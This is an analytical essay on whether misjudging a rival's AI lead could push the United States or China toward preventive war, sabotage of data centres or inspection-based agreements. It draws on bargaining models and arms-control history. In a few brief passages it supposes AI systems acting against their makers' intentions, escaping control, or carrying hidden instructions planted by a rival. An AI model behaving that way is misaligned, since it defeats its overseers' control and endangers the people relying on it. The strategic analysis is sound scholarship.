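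Several mistakes about an AI lead could end in war. A trailing state might overestimate the leader's AI, or the leader might expect to lose its advantage sooner than it will. Either might suspect a secret project that does not exist, or fail to notice that power has already shifted.

### Which beliefs favour an attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether a race for AGI could tempt states to attack. RAND's later version is called *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. As Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, reports, the study uses four variables:

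- what kind of power shift leaders expect
- how well the available ways of stopping it would work
- what those ways would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, where "conflict" covers excessive demands from a stronger rival as well as armed attack

The bargaining models include the size of the shift, the cost of war and, in some versions, how long a war would keep the rival from arming. But they assume that a stronger rival will demand more. Burdette and Demelash treat this assumption as a belief that leaders may or may not hold. A government that trusts its rival to leave it alone has no reason to attack, however large it expects the shift to be.

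Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The danger grows if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first country to develop AGI. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind may feel it has time to catch up. These are judgments based on three scenarios, since no race for AGI has ended yet.

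Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks future conflict over AI probably depends on whether leaders are convinced that AGI will be enormously powerful. Informing leaders is therefore risky, because one who understands the technology better might be more willing to attack. But on the study's own variables, a convinced leader would attack only if the rival were also hostile and the attack would work with tolerable losses.

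Another RAND paper, whose abstract appears in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, suggests that uncertainty about AGI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large and how close the danger is. In the earlier example with two possible sizes of shift, the outcome depended on whether the government's estimate of the danger was below or above the threshold for war.

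### A trailing state expects too much of the leader's AI

Suppose China expects an American company to build AI so capable that China could no longer protect its interests, and it destroys American data centres to prevent this. If the AI would have made little military difference, this is a mistaken preventive war. Neither China nor the American engineers can be sure how much the AI would shift power, so the uncertainty is mostly shared.

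The two-size example fits this case, but it gave the declining state a 90% chance of winning a war today, and a country that trails in AI may be at best evenly matched with the leader. Suppose its chance of winning is 50% now and will fall to 40% if AI matters little in war, or to 10% if AI is decisive. War today is worth 4 to the trailing state, while the best peace is worth 5.5 if the shift is small and 2.8 if it is large. The state therefore attacks only if it thinks a large shift is more than about 56% likely, compared with 41% in the original example.

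The result is very sensitive to the cost of war. If the trailing state's own cost doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 per period, it attacks only if it is at least 93% sure that the shift will be large. If its cost triples, it never attacks. The two officials who put the chance of a large shift at 49% and 25% would both choose peace even at a cost of 0.1.

Even if China knew almost exactly what an American laboratory had built, it could still misjudge what the technology would do. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney expects China to follow American AI development closely, since it has capable spies and American laboratories probably cannot keep them out. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important field.) But he thinks predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is far harder than tracking its development.

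The error could also go the other way. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence. If the doubters are wrong, China might be taken by surprise. In the two-size example, this kind of doubt prevents war.

How fast AI improves determines whether the trailing state learns the truth in time. Delaney thinks very fast progress might catch China unawares, while very slow progress might never give the United States a decisive advantage. Progress over months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond. China would then be less likely to attack over a false alarm, but it would also be able to attack if the alarm proved justified.

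### A leader expects to lose its advantage too soon

A country that already had AGI might attack to keep others from getting it. Burdette and Demelash consider this more likely than an attack to stop a rival from getting AGI first. The bargaining models suggest some reasons. A country with AGI would know more about what AGI could do, so it would have less need to average over the possibilities that AGI is harmless and that it is decisive. It would probably also have better odds in a war than a country without AGI, and might have some protection against retaliation.

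The main unknown is when the rival will catch up, as in Bas and Coe's arrival-rate model. With the numbers from the earlier illustration and one-year periods, the leader attacks if it expects its rival to catch up within about nine years on average. Published estimates put today's AI lead at months. A leader that expected its rival to catch up in six months, when it would really take eighteen, would attack either way, because both are well under nine years.

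The same kind of mistake can change the leader's decision if war would do it more harm. Doubling that harm shortens the break-even wait to about three years. A leader that expected to be caught in about a year, when the true average was five years, would then start a war that it would have avoided with a better estimate.

AI does not fit this model well, because in the model a country either has the new weapon or lacks it, and power stops shifting once both countries have it. An AI leader can keep improving its systems while its rival copies the older ones. Delaney stresses that supremacy depends on the gap between the two countries, and that no threshold automatically gives it to the country that reaches superintelligence a week earlier. A rival might reach the leader's present level in six months and still be six months behind. If the leader expects to lose its advantage when the rival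 reaches that level, it will overestimate the danger.

The belief that a first-mover advantage would last alarms the trailing state, which could expect to be weaker for a very long time, but it should reassure the leader, because a rival that gets AGI later would remain weaker. A leader has the strongest reason to attack if it thinks its monopoly on AGI gives it an enormous advantage that would disappear once the monopoly ended.

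### A state suspects a secret project

A secret AI project could be a military programme or a model that a company uses internally and has not announced. As long as both countries develop AI openly, each knows that the other is working on it but not how far the work has gone. This situation most closely matches Bas and Coe's model of intelligence reports, in which a long period without reports can itself lead to an attack.

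In the model, spies can sometimes tell exactly which stage a programme has reached. A nuclear programme has to produce fissile material, which inspectors can weigh, but AI development has no stages that clear. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sees no obvious threshold at which a state should attack. Delaney considers one candidate, the point at which AI starts to speed up AI research, but calls it fuzzy. A country could also enlarge its data centres and training runs a little at a time, so that no single step provoked a response.

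Under these conditions, even a steady supply of reports may not settle how close a rival is. Two analysts could read the same stolen document and disagree about whether it described a useful programming assistant or the start of an intelligence explosion. The model also assumes that both governments know immediately when the weapon is ready, but a laboratory could use a decisive AI system inside its own data centres without telling anyone.

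If the two countries agreed to stop developing more powerful AI, each would instead be uncertain whether the other had secretly decided to continue, as in Debs and Monteiro's model. Delaney warns that a state might secretly try to develop superintelligence, and that both would feel pressure to cheat first if they weren't confident that the other was complying. An agreement without good inspections could therefore create the kind of doubt that surrounded Iraq's weapons programs.

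The model of secret arming needs some adjustment for AI, because it assumes that arming is an expense, which a state will avoid if it expects to be caught. Open AI development can earn money and has many civilian uses, so a threat meant to deter it must outweigh those benefits as well. A secret project would be easier to deter in this respect, since the state could not openly sell what it made.

### A state does not notice that power has shifted

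A country might already be weaker than it thinks. Suppose an AI system has greatly improved the United States' odds of winning a war against China, but China does not believe this. In a dispute, China might make demands that would have been reasonable before the change, and the United States might prefer fighting to accepting them. The uncertainty is about the present balance of power, so models of private information fit this case better than models of preventive war.

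Slantchev's formula shows how much disagreement this would take. Suppose the United States has a 90% chance of winning if its AI works as intended and a 50% chance if it does not. Suppose also that American leaders are 80% sure the AI works, while Chinese leaders think this only 20% likely. Their estimates of the chance of an American victory then differ by 24 percentage points. No settlement satisfies both governments if the total cost of war is 0.2 of the stake, but they can still settle if it is 0.3.

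The United States could narrow the disagreement by showing China what its AI can do. But if the US advantage depended on secretly breaking into Chinese systems, revealing this would let China fix the vulnerability and end the advantage.

Tingley's experiments suggest that a rising state can also fail to see how much its growth alarms others. An American government that thought of AI mainly as a source of economic growth might press China over an unrelated dispute without realising that Chinese leaders saw the pressure as part of a bid for dominance.

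Taiwan is the most likely place for such a mistake, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war. They also worry that a weaker state that feared a sudden attack might try to protect its nuclear forces by letting AI systems make launch decisions, and that an error by those systems could then start a nuclear war.

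### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to stop one another from getting too far ahead in AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack because each could destroy the other in return. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, they argue, its rivals will sabotage the project, either covertly, by degrading the training of a model, or physically, by damaging data centres. A state that expects this response has reason not to make such a bid.

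On this argument, the leading state's rivals would act whether or not it keeps control of the new AI, because waiting would be too dangerous in either case. If the state loses control, the AI itself threatens everyone's survival. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate its rivals.

This is close to Debs and Monteiro's result that the threat of attack can keep a rising state from arming. In the earlier illustration, the threat did so only if the chance of detection was at least 75%.

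To deter the leader by threatening sabotage, rivals have to know what it is training, recognise when that becomes dangerous and still have time to disable it. A count of data centres is not enough. Rivals also have to recognise when the leader is holding back, since a country that expects sabotage whatever it does gains nothing by restraint.

Delaney divides the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is, assuming the previous ones are true. To keep the example simple, he makes the United States the leader and China the state that threatens sabotage.

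| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% |
| China responds with sabotage or attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25%, Delaney's estimate of the probability that this kind of deterrence will slow AI development by at least six months. Lowering each of the three by 15 percentage points reduces the result to 11%, and raising each by 15 points increases it to 48%.

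The same estimates imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. That outcome is the most likely to lead to war, but 17% is not the probability of war, because the attacks could be limited to computer networks. Delaney also warns that the claims affect one another. If China expects the United States to escalate, it is less likely to attack.

Delaney considers whether the United States could prevent an attack by promising not to use superintelligence against China. He doubts that anything it did beforehand could bind the United States once it had a decisive advantage, since other countries could no longer punish it for breaking its word. The United States might build the promise into the AI, so that the AI refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks attempts to build a replacement without this rule. He thinks American leaders may be unwilling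 to accept such a strict constraint.

### Sabotage without any misjudgment

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to show how two states could sabotage each other even though both would be better off cooperating. Its simplest model is a Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China. In an example with invented numbers, each state gets 3 if both hold back. If only one sabotages the other, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. If both do it, each gets 1. Each state does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so both choose sabotage and end up with 1.

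Neither state misjudges the other's AI in this example. Better intelligence would not change the decision to sabotage, because that is the better option in every case.

Root then adds repeated encounters between the two states, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that might follow from an AGI breakthrough. Each addition makes the competition more dangerous. Repetition can help sustain cooperation in an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, but when power is shifting, a longer future can make bargaining harder, as in the theory that Tingley tested.

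Dangers that both states share could make cooperation possible. Root counts the misuse of AI, its spread to other groups, and systems that act against their makers' intentions among these dangers. Suppose that any sabotage leads to a reckless race that leaves each state worse off by a further 2. A state that sabotages a cooperative rival now gets 2, which is less than the 3 it gets by holding back, so mutual restraint can last. But a state that expects sabotage still does better by sabotaging too, because it loses 1 instead of 2. Even when the shared danger is large, each state needs some reason to trust that the other will hold back.

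### Why leaders might not attack

Rendall and colleagues argue that leaders may not believe AI will shift power between states, which is one reason to doubt that states would fight a preventive war over it. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That would reduce the risk of war, but it could also lead them to neglect the danger of losing control of AI.

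Mazarr finds no sign that either the American or the Chinese government expects a sudden strategic defeat. He says that American leaders assume they can stay ahead, and that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual competition in which the use of AI matters as much as how capable the best models are. American politics offers some evidence against this view. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But a politician can want to win a technological race without expecting the winner to be able to disarm the loser.

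Mazarr thinks AI will advance through many small and uneven steps. It may improve quickly at programming but much more slowly at biology or military planning, so no country would gain an overwhelming advantage all at once. This is a good reason to expect a smaller shift, but gradual change alone does not rule out a preventive war. Krainin showed that small shifts can add up to a loss so large that the declining state prefers to fight at the start.

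The risk of nuclear retaliation is a stronger reason for restraint. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they accept that a state might take the risk if it expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI is visibly going through an intelligence explosion. A suspected AI breakthrough, though, would be much harder to identify and give up than the missiles in Cuba, which American planes could photograph and the Soviet Union could remove.

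AI might also weaken states' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether AI will fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. If the leading state could disarm its rival, attacking would become less dangerous for the leader, and the rival would have more reason to act earlier, while it could still retaliate.

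An attack might also fail to stop a rival's AI. Missiles can destroy data centres, but engineers can keep copies of trained models elsewhere and will remember the methods that worked. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A country under attack could move development to underground sites or spread a model's training across many places.

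Delaney replies that the necessary computing power is now very concentrated and would take time and money to protect. Even a temporary disruption might let China catch up. China might also insert hidden instructions into American AI, or merely claim that it had. If the Americans could not disprove the claim, they might hesitate to use their own systems in war.

An attack that delayed American AI by six months would roughly cancel a six-month lead if China kept working at full speed. But Chinese laboratories learn a great deal from American ones, so an attack would probably slow China too. Delaney also expects the United States to escalate if China sabotaged American AI while continuing to race. He thinks China would have a better chance of a settlement if it accepted limits on its own AI.

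Making data centres harder to destroy would weaken the case for attacking them. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant sites. RAND has also published a strategy called AGI Rideout, which aims to make the AI industry more resilient without slowing its progress. Mazarr would add formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI. But construction takes time, and a rival that expected to lose its last chance to strike might become more willing to attack before the work was finished.

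Mazarr and supporters of sabotage deterrence disagree most deeply about what states would do when they were unsure. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to restrain everyone, while Mazarr expects each side to watch the other with growing suspicion and misread what it sees. Supporters can answer that a threat can work without a clear trigger. Delaney points out that Russia does not know exactly when NATO would shoot down one of its aircraft, but is more careful because it might. This comparison favours deterrence too much, however, because an aircraft crossing a border is much easier to see than a breakthrough in a laboratory.

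### What a government would have to believe

A rough calculation shows how strong a government's beliefs would have to be. Let m be the chance that a rival's AI will bring a decisive shift, w the chance that an attack would prevent it, and r the chance that the attack would start a nuclear war. Let L be the harm from the shift and N the harm from nuclear war. If the two harms simply add up and other costs are left out, an attack looks worthwhile when

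m × w × L > r × N.

The table applies this to three kinds of attack, all with invented probabilities.

| Attack | Chance it prevents the shift | Chance it starts a nuclear war | Belief in a decisive shift needed if both harms are equal | Belief needed if nuclear war is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 10% | 1% | 10% | 20% |
| Covert sabotage of data centres | 20% | 6% | 30% | 60% |
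| Missile strikes | 40% | 30% | 75% | never enough |

To choose missile strikes, a government would have to be fairly sure that the shift was coming and would be decisive, and to regard it as about as bad as nuclear war. It would also have to believe that a strike had a real chance of success, that nothing less dangerous would work, and that waiting for better evidence would mean losing the opportunity. The calculation leaves out conventional retaliation and lost trade, so the real requirements would be stricter.

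A government could order a cyberattack on much weaker suspicion than it would need for the other two attacks. The official who thinks a decisive shift is 25% likely would approve a cyberattack under either assumption in the table, but would reject the other two. The first result of a misjudged AI lead is therefore more likely to be sabotage than open war.

Delaney thinks sabotage could give both sides time to negotiate. China might begin with cyberattacks to show what it would not tolerate, and the United States could respond before anything worse happened. But he also warns that an attack on AI may look more aggressive than the attacker intended, because AI is closely tied to the economy and the armed forces. If the same data centres served American laboratories and the military, US officials might not be able to tell whether China was trying to slow an AI project or preparing for war.

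## Whether better information prevents war

When a declining state can watch its rival closely, the two sides avoid war in one of the earlier models but fight in another. In the illustration of secret arming, war stops altogether once the detection probability reaches 75%, because the rising state no longer finds arming worthwhile. In the illustration of a programme that both sides know about, a declining state with a clear view of the programme's progress knows how long it can safely wait, and it attacks just before its rival finishes the weapon.

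### Whether a threat can stop the programme

The results differ because the rising state has different choices in each model. In Debs and Monteiro's model, it decides whether to arm, so a credible threat can dissuade it. In Bas and Coe's 2012 model, work on the weapon continues whatever its rival does. A government that could choose would be unlikely to pay for a weapon that its rival was certain to destroy just before completion. It would stop, or seek concessions in return for stopping.

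Bas and Coe defend their assumption partly on the grounds that states have poor information about their rivals' programmes. The United States could not see enough of the Soviet programme to police an agreement against it, and Egypt could not see enough of Israel's. The assumption is therefore weakest in their case of perfect visibility, because a state that can follow every step of a rival's programme can also check whether the rival keeps a promise to end it.

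Whether better detection prevents war also depends on the cost of the programme. In the illustration of secret arming, the new weapons are worth 0.4, war costs 0.2 and arming costs 0.1, so certain detection keeps the rising state from arming and peace holds. But if the programme instead earns a profit of 0.05, perhaps because it also produces electricity or commercial software, and the rising state keeps this profit even if its rival attacks, the rising state arms however likely detection is. The declining state then always attacks, even when detection is certain, because it would lose more to the weapons than to a war.

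The example is exaggerated because the declining state in this model leaves its rival no better off in peace than in war, so an attack does not punish the rival. A real attack would hurt the rival, and fear of it might stop a mildly profitable programme. Both sides would also prefer a payment of a little over 0.05 to a war that costs 0.2, if the declining state could check what it was paying for.

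One test of which model fits a case is what the rising state did after its rival discovered the programme and made threats. States have responded differently. The Soviet Union kept working on its bomb under an American nuclear monopoly. Iran stopped its work on weapon design in 2003, according to American intelligence. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended, according to the Iraq Survey Group. A halt is only weak evidence that a threat worked, since money or domestic politics may have caused it. But the record also omits governments that never started a programme because they feared discovery, which makes threats look less effective than they are.

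### What inspectors reveal to an attacker

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why a state that is not arming may still refuse to let its rival inspect it. Inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack the base. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting state would rather attack than comply.

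The running example shows how these requirements conflict. War now is worth 8 to the declining state and nothing to the rising state. Working on the weapon lowers the rising state's payoff by 0.1 per period and has a 20% chance of success. If it succeeds, the rising state could secure 4 by fighting. Without an agreement, the declining state attacks because the 20% chance is above the 11% threshold.

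An agreement would save the 2 that war destroys, and the declining state can offer up to this amount as a reward for not arming. A rising state that cheats loses the reward if inspectors catch it, and also if it completes the weapon. Let S be the reward and τ the chance that inspectors catch cheating in a given period. In Coe and Vaynman's condition, the rising state complies if

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × S ≥ 0.9 × 0.2 × 4 − 0.1.

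The right side is the gain from cheating, and the left side is what the cheater could lose. With a reward of 2, inspectors need only an 18% chance of catching a cheat in each period.

Now suppose the inspections also show the declining state where to aim, so that it would be more likely to win a war and would lose less in fighting it. The agreement then has to give the declining state a larger share to keep it from attacking, which leaves less to reward the rising state.

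| Value of war to the declining state once inspectors are inside | Largest reward for not arming | Chance of detection needed per period |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (inspectors learn nothing else of use) | 2 | 18% |
| 8.5 | 1.5 | 32% |
| 9 | 1 | 61% |
| 9.3 | 0.7 | 98% |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | No agreement is possible |

Wider access for inspectors raises the chance of detection, but it may also raise the value of war to the inspecting state. Whether any agreement is possible depends on which rises faster. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. On their account, hidden arming therefore causes war only if the inspecting state also cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns, which is another commitment problem.

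Inspections reveal more unrelated information at sites that also have other uses. A ban on producing fissile material requires visits to a few large plants that work slowly, but a ban on turning that material into bombs could require visits to many military bases, because the work is small in scale, quick and easy to disguise as testing of ordinary explosives. Coe and Vaynman use this difference to explain the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, which gave inspectors extensive access to reactors and enrichment plants but did not monitor the bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb.

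### The evidence from arms control

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Warships took years to build in yards that spies could watch, so governments could check compliance without inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and only close inspection would have revealed which they were doing. The British government resisted inspections because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, a problem one minister described as the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen how low the stocks were, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

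The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same difficulty over missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could not track reliably. In the early 1980s the American government proposed inspections of any missile site at any time. The Soviet government refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such visits to their own factories either. Negotiators later narrowed the inspections, and the Americans devised a sensor for a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. The talks produced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

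The negotiators' technical work was only part of the explanation. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and by then the country had a new leader, whose wish for better relations with the West could have made the same risks look smaller.

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq. The United States was helping Saddam Hussein's opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors needed access to Saddam's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work but were also his homes, and they needed to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes but also protected him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind.

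Saddam had a motive for obstructing inspections that the debate about bluffing leaves out, which was to protect his regime. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz, whose research Coe and Vaynman draw on, found no evidence that Saddam was deliberately ambiguous about his weapons to deter Iran. Other scholars cite statements by Saddam and his deputy prime minister that he was. In recordings of meetings that the Americans captured, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. These recordings are better evidence of why Iraq blocked particular visits than explanations given after its defeat, though Saddam may have wanted both to protect his regime and to deter Iran.

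Coe and Vaynman go too far in concluding that the war would not have happened without this conflict between transparency and security. A government that wanted Saddam gone for other reasons might have rejected even perfect proof that he had disarmed. Coe and Vaynman argue that enough inspectors could have supplied such proof, because the Iraq Survey Group did so at modest cost, but the group worked after an invasion had removed the regime that was obstructing inspectors.

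The three arms races in the study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending in the past two centuries. That share shows how much is at stake, but it doesn't measure how much better-designed inspections would have saved. The pattern across the cases is more persuasive than any single case, because governments repeatedly accepted limits that they could check from outside and refused limits that would have required letting rivals in to inspect.

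### Doubt as a deterrent

*Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (Benson and Wen 2012) compares two versions of the same crisis, one with inspections and one without, to test whether doubt about a state's weapons can protect it. In both, a strong state worries that a weaker one will get nuclear weapons. Some weaker states badly want them, while others would want them only for use in a war, and the strong state cannot tell which kind it faces. It can see whether the weaker state has armed only if there are inspections.

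Doubt can prevent an attack. Suppose the strong state thinks there is a 25% chance that its rival badly wants the weapons, and only such a rival would arm. The strong state would lose 0.5 if it let the rival arm, 0.4 if it attacked an armed rival, and 0.1 if it attacked an unarmed one. Buying the weapons back would cost more than 0.4. The average loss is 0.175 from attacking and only 0.125 from doing nothing, so the strong state holds back. But if inspectors report that the rival is arming, the strong state has good reason to think it faces the dangerous kind. The loss it expects from doing nothing may then exceed the loss from war, so it may attack.

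Benson and Wen find that doubt makes war less likely only under a narrow set of conditions like these. The conditions are even less realistic than they look, because inspections lead to war here only if the weaker state prefers fighting with its new weapons to being left alone without them. If it prefers to be left alone, the threat of attack keeps it from arming, and inspections bring peace. Under all the other conditions Benson and Wen consider, inspections either make war less likely or don't change its likelihood.

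In the model, a state that allows inspections also extracts more concessions than one with a suspected weapons programme, because a government is more willing to make concessions when it can check that the weapons are gone. Benson and Wen see this in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members accept inspections and receive help with civilian nuclear technology. In 2010 the IAEA spent $114 million on 890 such projects.

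The inspectors in the model report only whether a state has armed. They learn nothing about its defences or where its ruler sleeps, so the model leaves out the danger that made Saddam obstruct inspections. It therefore supports only inspections limited to checking whether a state has armed.

### Why deals come early or late

Monitoring is of little use if the two governments cannot reach a deal to monitor. Bas and Coe find that a state will agree to stop its nuclear programme only if costly conflict would otherwise follow. They expect nonproliferation deals when the programme is rudimentary or seems close to success, but seldom in between, and they report that the historical record supports this.

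The declining state backs an early deal with the threat of sanctions and a late one with the threat of immediate war, which is a stronger punishment. But it must also offer more in a late deal, because its rival is giving up a weapon that it almost has. A rival that expects this better offer will refuse the early deal and continue its weapons programme. In the middle of the programme, the threat of war is probably not yet believable.

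Better information about a rival's progress can help the two sides find a deal, but the deal may require large concessions. It also changes what the rising state wants to reveal. A state that is close to success usually has reason to hide it, but it may want its rival to know if it expects the rival to make an offer before attacking.

### Monitoring AI

Large data centres are easy to see but the work inside them is not, so AI combines the features that made warships easy to limit with those that made aircraft hard to limit. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's theory to an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Both could keep developing AI, but each would have to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computing power, and let the other monitor it.

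Under this plan, laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving a trace. A jointly run office would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if the two did not match. Chips might also produce cryptographic proof of how a company had used them without disclosing training details. To address other unknowns, governments could also place evaluators inside laboratories or exchange test results.

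| Measure | What a rival could learn | What would stay unknown | What else it might give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring chips and data centres | Whether a large training run is under way | How capable the model will be | How fast the country can mobilise computing power, and which sites do secret work |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | How capable unreleased models are | Whether there is a secret project elsewhere | Training methods and gaps in security |
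| Sharing test results | How a particular model scores | Whether the laboratory has a better one | Which tasks the model still fails |

Monitoring computing power is reasonable for now, because a large training run produces evidence before the model exists. But more efficient methods could let a laboratory build a dangerous model below the limit, and a model can gain abilities after training if its developer gives it more computing power to reason with. Daley therefore treats the limit as a warning sign that governments would have to keep revising. The warning must also come quickly, because once a laboratory has finished and copied a model, it is too late to stop it by discovering the training run.

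Published estimates of the AI lead leave out unreleased models, which is one of their largest errors. Evaluators inside a laboratory could correct it, but deciding whom to admit is difficult. A rival government would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by the laboratory or its own government, and evaluators from the rival's side could take training secrets home. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral third party for such cases, but the United Nations inspectors in Iraq were supposed to be neutral, and the CIA reportedly had people among them.

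Test results reveal less, and a government could check them if the laboratory let it put its own questions to the model from outside the laboratory. But they would also be the easiest to manipulate, because a laboratory could submit a weaker model or choose settings that made a strong one perform badly.

AI also changes inspections. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that new technology does not always make arms control easier, because tools that improve monitoring may also improve espionage. Daley applies this to records from data centres. A series of harmless-looking reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite pictures and data on power use and hiring, the reports might reveal when the laboratory expected to finish its next model. A government would also have to consider what a rival could learn from the same records in five years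 with better AI.

Daley expects these problems to make one another worse. A government that fears spying discloses less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Politicians in the other country who dislike the agreement can use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which increase the fear of spying. He cites the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, the kind that governments would have needed inspections to detect.

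Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring that reveals whether a country is complying and little else, and that lets the inspected country check what the other side collected and kept. Recent research has reduced leaks of other information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that its methods would work against a determined government. Daley also accepts that a country expecting a decisive and lasting lead would have no reason to warn its rival.

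### When the truth is alarming

The most important question is how much future AI systems would change a war. Neither side knows the answer, and even perfect monitoring of AI would not provide it. Monitoring could settle smaller questions, and the effect of those answers depends on what a government believed before.

The two officials in the earlier example disagreed about how likely AI gains were to compound and how likely the resulting systems were to be decisive in war. One put both chances at 50% and preferred peace, while the other put both at 70% and favoured an attack. If inspectors find that the gains are compounding, the first official's estimate of the danger rises from 25% to 50%, above the 41% threshold for war. If they find no compounding, the second official's estimate falls from 49% to zero.

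| Chance the official gives each step | Risk of war without inspections | Risk of war with inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 70% | 100% | 70% |

The risks in the right-hand column assume that each official's own odds are correct, that inspectors never make mistakes and that the declining state can only attack or accept the shift. Under those assumptions, the same inspection could lead to war if doubt would have kept the declining state from attacking, or prevent war if doubt would have led it to attack. If the declining state could instead use the findings to negotiate a limit, it would not have to attack in either case. Inspections are therefore safer as part of an agreement than when they only provide information.

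### Reassuring a rival about intentions

A government that cannot prove how capable its AI will become may still be able to show that it does not intend to use it for conquest. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained an overwhelming advantage from AI. They do not claim that such reassurance is the best way to prevent a war. They doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but are concerned that rivals may fear it anyway.

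A promise is more convincing if breaking it would hurt the country that made it. A president might announce the policy publicly, so that breaking it would damage the country's reputation. Patell and Guest share Delaney's worry that a country with overwhelming power could break its word without suffering much for it. They add that even if the present government is sincere, its successor may not be, or power may change what leaders want. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it.

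Uncertainty makes it easier to keep a rival from attacking. A rival will fear for its survival only if it thinks that an overwhelming advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that the United States would use it against the rival. Suppose Chinese leaders put the chance of the first at 60%, the second at 70% if the first is true, and the third at 60% if both are true. They would then see about a 25% chance that the United States will gain such an advantage and use it against China. If they would attack at anything above 20%, measures that lowered the last figure from 60% to 40% would be enough, because the overall chance would fall to about 17%. But if they were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, the same measures would lower the overall chance only from 60% to 40%, still twice the level at which they would attack.

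The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates a drawback of openness about capabilities. Proof that American AI was about to become overwhelming would make American promises both more important and harder to believe. Rivals might expect to catch up eventually, and would then need the promises to hold only until they did. Better evidence that the American lead would last would take away that reassurance too.

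Patell and Guest, like Delaney, consider building the promise into the AI, in their case through the rules that govern how a model behaves. They also consider changing how the government decides to use AI. A rival would still need to see that the government was actually using a model with those rules, so reassurance about intentions faces the same problem of inspection. The reassurance would also have to cover private companies. When Google DeepMind built a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the achievement as part of American state power.

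### The danger of expecting to win

Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technologies, thinks uncertainty about AI could help keep the peace. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he argues that governments cannot be confident of winning, because they do not know what AI will be able to do next, what their rivals have built or stolen, or how new weapons would perform against an enemy that adapts. He expects most of this uncertainty to last, whatever governments spend on intelligence. A state that cannot count on victory has reason to look for arrangements that would protect it if it lost.

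On this view, a breakthrough that made the winner obvious would be dangerous even before anyone used it. The side that expected to lose might think its survival was at stake and take extreme risks. Drexler mentions a nuclear explosion high above the coast, which could destroy unprotected electronics hundreds of kilometres inland, including data centres, without directly harming people. A government might gamble that its victim would retaliate in kind rather than attack the attacker's cities.

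The bargaining models support part of this argument, since proof that a rival is winning can be enough to make a declining state go to war. But they do not support the idea that doubt reliably makes governments cautious, and neither does the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Cheney. Uncertainty about who is ahead may also make governments race harder.

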